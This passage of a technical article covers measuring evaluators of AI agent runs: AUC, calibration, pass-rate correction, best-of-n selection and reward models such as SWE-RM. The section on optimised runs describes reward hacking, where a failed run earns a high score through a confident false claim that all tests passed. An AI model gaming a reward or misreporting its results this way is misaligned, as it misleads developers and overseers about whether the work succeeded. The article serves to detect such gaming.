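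Hand proposed the *H measure*, which averages the loss over the same distribution of cost ratios for every classifier. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) say its advantage is that it accounts for the context of use without requiring a fixed cost ratio. But someone still has to choose the distribution, and *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation* (2015) reports that defenders of ROC analysis reject Hand's choice as unnatural.

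Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied in 2011 that AUC is coherent if the threshold does not depend on the cost. In their interpretation, the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen run. This amounts to accepting the top-scoring share of the runs, where the share is equally likely to be anything from none to all. If the two kinds of error are equally costly on average, the expected share of wrong decisions is

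½ − 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (AUC − ½)

This is 0.30 for both X and Y. The weights no longer depend on the evaluator, so a higher AUC on the same runs always means fewer wrong decisions on average.

The two sides describe different decisions. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) limits the charge that AUC is incoherent to cases in which the decision about an item depends only on its own score and the threshold. A gate for merging code works this way, but sending the lowest-scoring tenth of runs to a reviewer does not, because whether a run is in that tenth depends on the other runs' scores. Flach and colleagues' interpretation is closer to the reviewer case, although it assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to read any share of the runs, which is true of few reviewers. For users who pick the best threshold for each cost, they suggest measuring the area under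 a curve of the lowest achievable loss at each cost.

For a gate, plotting net benefit over the plausible range of *w* avoids most of the dispute. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) similarly recommend setting thresholds using what is known about the conditions of use, then comparing the expected losses. They also point out that the right way to set a threshold depends on calibration.

### Calibration

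If an evaluator's scores are calibrated, a user who knows *w* can work out the threshold without any further data. Accepting a run has a positive expected value when its chance of success is above *w*/(1 + *w*), so if *w* is 4 the threshold is 0.8. But suppose the scores are not calibrated, and only 60% of the runs scoring 0.9 succeed. Those runs all pass the threshold, but accepting one has an expected value of 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1, which is a loss of one hour in the code-review example.

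*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures this kind of mismatch. The tester sorts the runs into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the absolute difference between each bin's average score and the share of its runs that succeeded. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of runs in each bin.

Suppose an evaluator gives 500 runs a score of 0.9 and 60% of them succeed, and gives another 500 a score of 0.3 and 10% of them succeed. ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25, and AUC is 0.775. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 and 0.3 with 0.1 reduces ECE to 0 but leaves AUC at 0.775, because the order of the runs is the same. A low ECE does not guarantee a good AUC either. An evaluator that gave all 1,000 runs a score of 0.35, the base rate, would have an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5.

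SWE-RM, the run-reading model from earlier, is a real example. Shum and colleagues trained versions of it on the same amount of data with different proportions of successful and failed runs. On runs by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Max, the version trained on two successes per failure had an AUC of 0.755 and an ECE of 0.121. The version trained on eight failures per success ranked runs almost as well, with an AUC of 0.738, but its scores were too inaccurate to use as probabilities, with an ECE of 0.541.

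A strictly increasing function from scores to success rates, fitted on separate labelled runs, can correct the evaluator's calibration without changing its AUC. The correction may not hold on runs with a different base rate, because the success rate at each score, like precision, depends on the base rate.

ECE can be too low because overconfident and underconfident scores in the same bin cancel out. It tends to be too high in small sets. Even with perfect calibration, a bin of 50 runs, each with a 50% chance of success, has an average gap of about 0.06 between its mean score and its observed success rate.

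### Estimating a pass rate

A developer might want to know how often an agent succeeds on thousands of unlabelled runs. The share that an evaluator passes is usually a biased estimate, because it includes false positives and leaves out missed successes. If the true pass rate is *p*,

judged rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Solving for *p* gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

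*p* = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose an evaluator passes 30% of runs and has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2. The corrected pass rate is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 16.7%. Out of 1,000 runs, about 167 would be successes, and the evaluator would pass 133 of them. It would also pass 167 of the 833 failures, for a total of 300.

The denominator, TPR − FPR, equals 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC is calculated from the verdict, not the graded score behind it. As the verdict gets closer to chance, the denominator shrinks and the correction magnifies every error in the other numbers. For example, if the FPR on the new runs were actually 0.25, the judged rate would be 34.2% and the corrected estimate 23.6%, though the true rate would still be 16.7%.

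The estimate also needs an interval, because the TPR and FPR come from a limited number of labelled runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that combines this uncertainty with the uncertainty in the judged rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a bootstrap. In that study, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, with a TPR of 0.871 and an FPR of 0.032 on 164 labelled pairs. Each resample drew whole papers at random, along with new values for the TPR and FPR. For agent runs, the tester would draw whole tasks.

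Correction can be less precise than ignoring the evaluator altogether. The table assumes that people label 200 randomly chosen runs and the evaluator judges another 1,000. The true pass rate is 16.7%, and the TPR and FPR are 0.8 and 0.2. (The intervals use the published large-sample formulas.)

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±10.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.6 points |
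| Pass rate of the 200 labelled runs alone | ±5.2 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 points |

*Prediction-powered inference* subtracts the evaluator's average overstatement on the labelled runs from its judged rate on the unlabelled ones. The tuned version starts from the pass rate of the labelled runs and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the two judged rates. The fraction that minimises the variance is about a third here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

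In this example, 1,000 verdicts from the evaluator narrow the interval only from ±5.2 to ±4.6 points. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven language-model judges of chatbot answers was accurate enough for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. If the TPR equals 1 − FPR, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can help, even at a true pass rate of 50%.

An important advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it still works when the labelled runs have a different base rate from the new runs, as long as the TPR and FPR are the same. Suppose half the labelled runs succeed and the evaluator passes 50% of them, so its average error on those runs is zero. Prediction-powered inference would then leave the judged rate on the new runs at 30%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still reduce it to 16.7%.

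But the error rates may differ between agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with language models answering exam questions. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared TPR and FPR made the error worse, widening that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with verdict AUCs of 0.55 and 0.69 respectively.

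With separate labels for each model, tuned prediction-powered inference put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7, which had the right sign but was too large. A tester who wants to compare two agents should therefore label runs from both and check the evaluator's error rates on each. Fiedler warns that even if the interval for the difference in error rates includes zero, that is not enough to justify using the same rates for both. On maths questions the interval did include zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference between two models that were almost equally accurate.

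A judged fault rate of zero can be especially misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that looked for faults in a live transaction agent and found only about a fifth of them. On one batch, the judge reported no faults. The paper argues that a rate of zero sets no limit on the true fault rate without human labels. But it would set a limit if the judge had an independent one-in-five chance of catching each fault, since finding none in 1,000 turns would then put the fault rate below about 1.5%. However, the judge might never notice certain kinds of fault, and a zero would not limit how common those are.

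### Best-of-n selection

For best-of-n selection, only the highest-scoring attempt at each task matters. Suppose the 20 runs scored by X and Y are all attempts by one agent at one task, so 0.90 is the same-task AUC. The table shows how often the highest-scoring run succeeds if someone draws some of the 20 at random.

| Attempts drawn | X selects a success | Y selects a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
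| 2 | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 74% | 97% |
| 10 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

With two attempts, same-task AUC and the success rate fully determine the result. X's one bad mistake matters more as the number of attempts grows, because the draw is more likely to include the high-scoring failure.

Shum and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the amount of training data. Evaluators trained on more than 20,000 runs generally selected better as the number of attempts grew to 32. Those trained on fewer than 5,000 could get worse as attempts were added. They attribute the decline to runs unlike the training data, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a failure that the evaluator scores far too high.

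A tester can measure best-of-*k* performance directly from *n* recorded runs of each task. If no scores are tied, the run with the *j*-th highest score has the top score in C(*n* − *j*, *k* − 1) of the C(*n*, *k*) possible draws of *k* runs, where C counts combinations. Adding up these shares for the successful runs gives the exact success rate, without random sampling. The tester should compare this rate with the agent's average success rate, which random selection would achieve, and with the share of draws that contain at least one success, which is the most any evaluator could achieve.

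On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6% of tasks on average. Using SWE-RM to select the best of 32 attempts raised this to 62.0%. An older evaluator, from SWE-Gym, had almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on these runs (0.776 compared with 0.783), but selecting with it gave 51.2%, no better than a random choice.

The amount of text each evaluator can read may be part of the reason. Shum and colleagues list a limit of 32,000 tokens for the SWE-Gym evaluator and 256,000 for SWE-RM. In a separate test of SWE-RM, a limit of 32,000 left 87.5% of the runs without a score. Best-of-32 selection reached 67.4% with that limit and 74.4% with 256,000. An AUC calculated only on the scored runs would not show this loss.

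### SWE-RM and reward in training

An evaluator can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent attempts a task several times and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Shum and colleagues found that an evaluator that works well for best-of-n selection can still fail as a reward. When used to select runs, verifier A, an early version of their evaluator, raised the success rate by 4.7 points, and verifier B, another version, raised it by 4.5. Training with A as the reward improved the agent steadily, but training with B became unstable and collapsed.

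Verifier A had an AUC 0.095 higher than B's and was about three times better calibrated. B gave some successes surprisingly low scores and some failures very high ones. Shum and colleagues conclude that an evaluator used for training needs good AUC and calibration as well as good best-of-n performance.

A and B differed in AUC, calibration and training data, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference in results. Each learned from 20,000 runs, but A's data had two successes per failure and came from several agents and sources. B's data had four failures per success and came from one source, with no runs by the agents it would later score. The comparison also uses only one training curve per verifier.

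The AUC gap is also hard to interpret because the published AUC pools 32 runs of each of 500 tasks, so at most 0.2% of its pairs compare attempts at the same task. Best-of-n selection compares only attempts at the same task. Much of the gap may therefore come from pairs of runs on different tasks, and A and B may rank attempts at the same task about equally well. This is an inference, since the paper gives no same-task AUC.

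If it is right, the pooled gap may have little to do with the collapse. In the training method that Shum and colleagues describe, the agent attempts each task 16 times. The program subtracts the average reward of those attempts from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Adding the same amount to every score for a task has no effect, so it doesn't matter whether the evaluator is stricter on some tasks than on others.

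The order of attempts below the top does matter. Suppose two evaluators score four attempts at one task:

| | Success | Failure | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second evaluator | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second evaluator's reward after adjustment | +0.88 | +0.56 | +0.24 | −1.69 |

Both evaluators would select a success, but the second one's same-task AUC is only 0.5. Training on its rewards would make both failures more likely and strongly discourage one of the successes.

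Tasks that the agent always fails can also cause problems, even though they don't affect same-task AUC. Dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences between the scores of 16 failed attempts into full-sized rewards. A tester should check what raises the evaluator's scores on those tasks, for example whether longer reports score higher.

### The theory behind the three measures

Shum and colleagues' appendix links each measure to a different fault in training. If the evaluator's best-of-*k* success rate is 62%, a failure gets the largest reward among the *k* attempts in 38% of cases. The quantity 1 − AUC is the share of success-failure pairs in which the failure gets the larger reward. Poor calibration means the reward differs from the actual chance of success, and Shum and colleagues argue that this biases training and makes it noisier.

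Apart from ties, the first two links are true by definition, but the second must use same-task AUC if it is to describe training that compares attempts within a task. There is a gap in the appendix's argument that a calibrated reward gives the same expected training update as the true outcomes. An evaluator that gives every run the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it rewards every attempt equally, so the agent learns nothing from it.

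The appendix also claims, incorrectly, that miscalibration always adds variance to the update. Halving every score of a calibrated evaluator makes its calibration much worse, but the update keeps its direction and has a smaller variance. After the program divides by the standard deviation, halving the scores has no effect. Miscalibration can still harm training if it distorts the differences between attempts at the same task, but ECE doesn't measure that directly.

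Shum and colleagues' final training method combines the evaluator, SWE-RM, with tests. A run that passes the tests gets a reward of 1 plus its SWE-RM score, a finished run that fails gets the score alone, and an unfinished run gets the score minus 0.5. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a failed run can never get a higher reward than a successful one. The evaluator can only rank runs with the same test result and change the size of the reward gap between runs with different results.

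This combination reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for training with tests alone. The agent trained with SWE-RM alone improved quickly at first but ended up weaker. An agent trained with a third evaluator, which had similar best-of-n performance but lower AUC and worse calibration, did much worse. It solved 15.0% of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.3% for SWE-RM alone and 30.0% for tests alone. The third evaluator was trained on only 5,000 runs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of calibration either.

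### New agents and optimised runs

An AUC describes an evaluator's performance on a particular set of runs. SWE-RM had an AUC of 0.748 on runs by OpenHands-LM-32B, 0.783 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 0.768 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max, even though all three agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Two older evaluators also had their lowest AUC on the OpenHands-LM-32B runs and their highest on the Qwen3-Coder-Flash runs, so some sets of runs are probably harder to rank than others. An AUC reported for SWE-RM is therefore incomplete without the name of the agent that produced the runs.

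Training an agent to score well, or selecting runs that do, changes the set further because it favours whatever the evaluator overrates. Suppose 1% of an agent's failures contain a trick that earns a higher score than any success, such as a confident claim that all tests passed. If AUC is 0.95 on the other failures, it is 0.94 overall, so the trick barely affects the result. But training with this evaluator as the reward will make the trick more common. Once half the failures contain it, AUC is 0.475, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

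Selection has the same effect without any training. If 1% of attempts contain the trick, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts does, and the evaluator will select one that does. Shum and colleagues' results got worse with larger pools, which fits this explanation, although they did not identify the features that misled their evaluators. They also did not report AUC on runs produced during reinforcement learning, which a reader would need to tell whether an evaluator still works as a reward.

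A developer who trains against an evaluator should repeat the AUC check at intervals, using new runs from the current agent and reference outcomes that are not used in the reward. A rising average score with a flat true success rate is a clear warning. For best-of-n selection, the tester should check the selected runs separately, since they may be a small and unusual part of the original set.

### Tasks without a reference outcome

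A good AUC on tasks with tests or answer keys is weak evidence that the evaluator will grade well on tasks that no program can check, because the two kinds of task may differ in ways that affect its grading. For instance, a coding task with tests usually has a precise description, while a request to improve a website's design does not.

A judge's AUC can differ widely even between two kinds of exam question. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma's answers had an AUC of 0.70 in maths and 0.55 in biology. A tester who had only the maths result could not have predicted the lower AUC in biology.

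The best check is to have people label a sample of runs from the new tasks without seeing the evaluator's scores. With fifty successes and fifty failures, each from a different task, an AUC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.69 to 0.91. This is wide, but it can rule out performance close to chance. The sample should be random or cover the whole range of scores in known proportions. If people read only the high-scoring runs, they will miss the successes that the evaluator scored too low.
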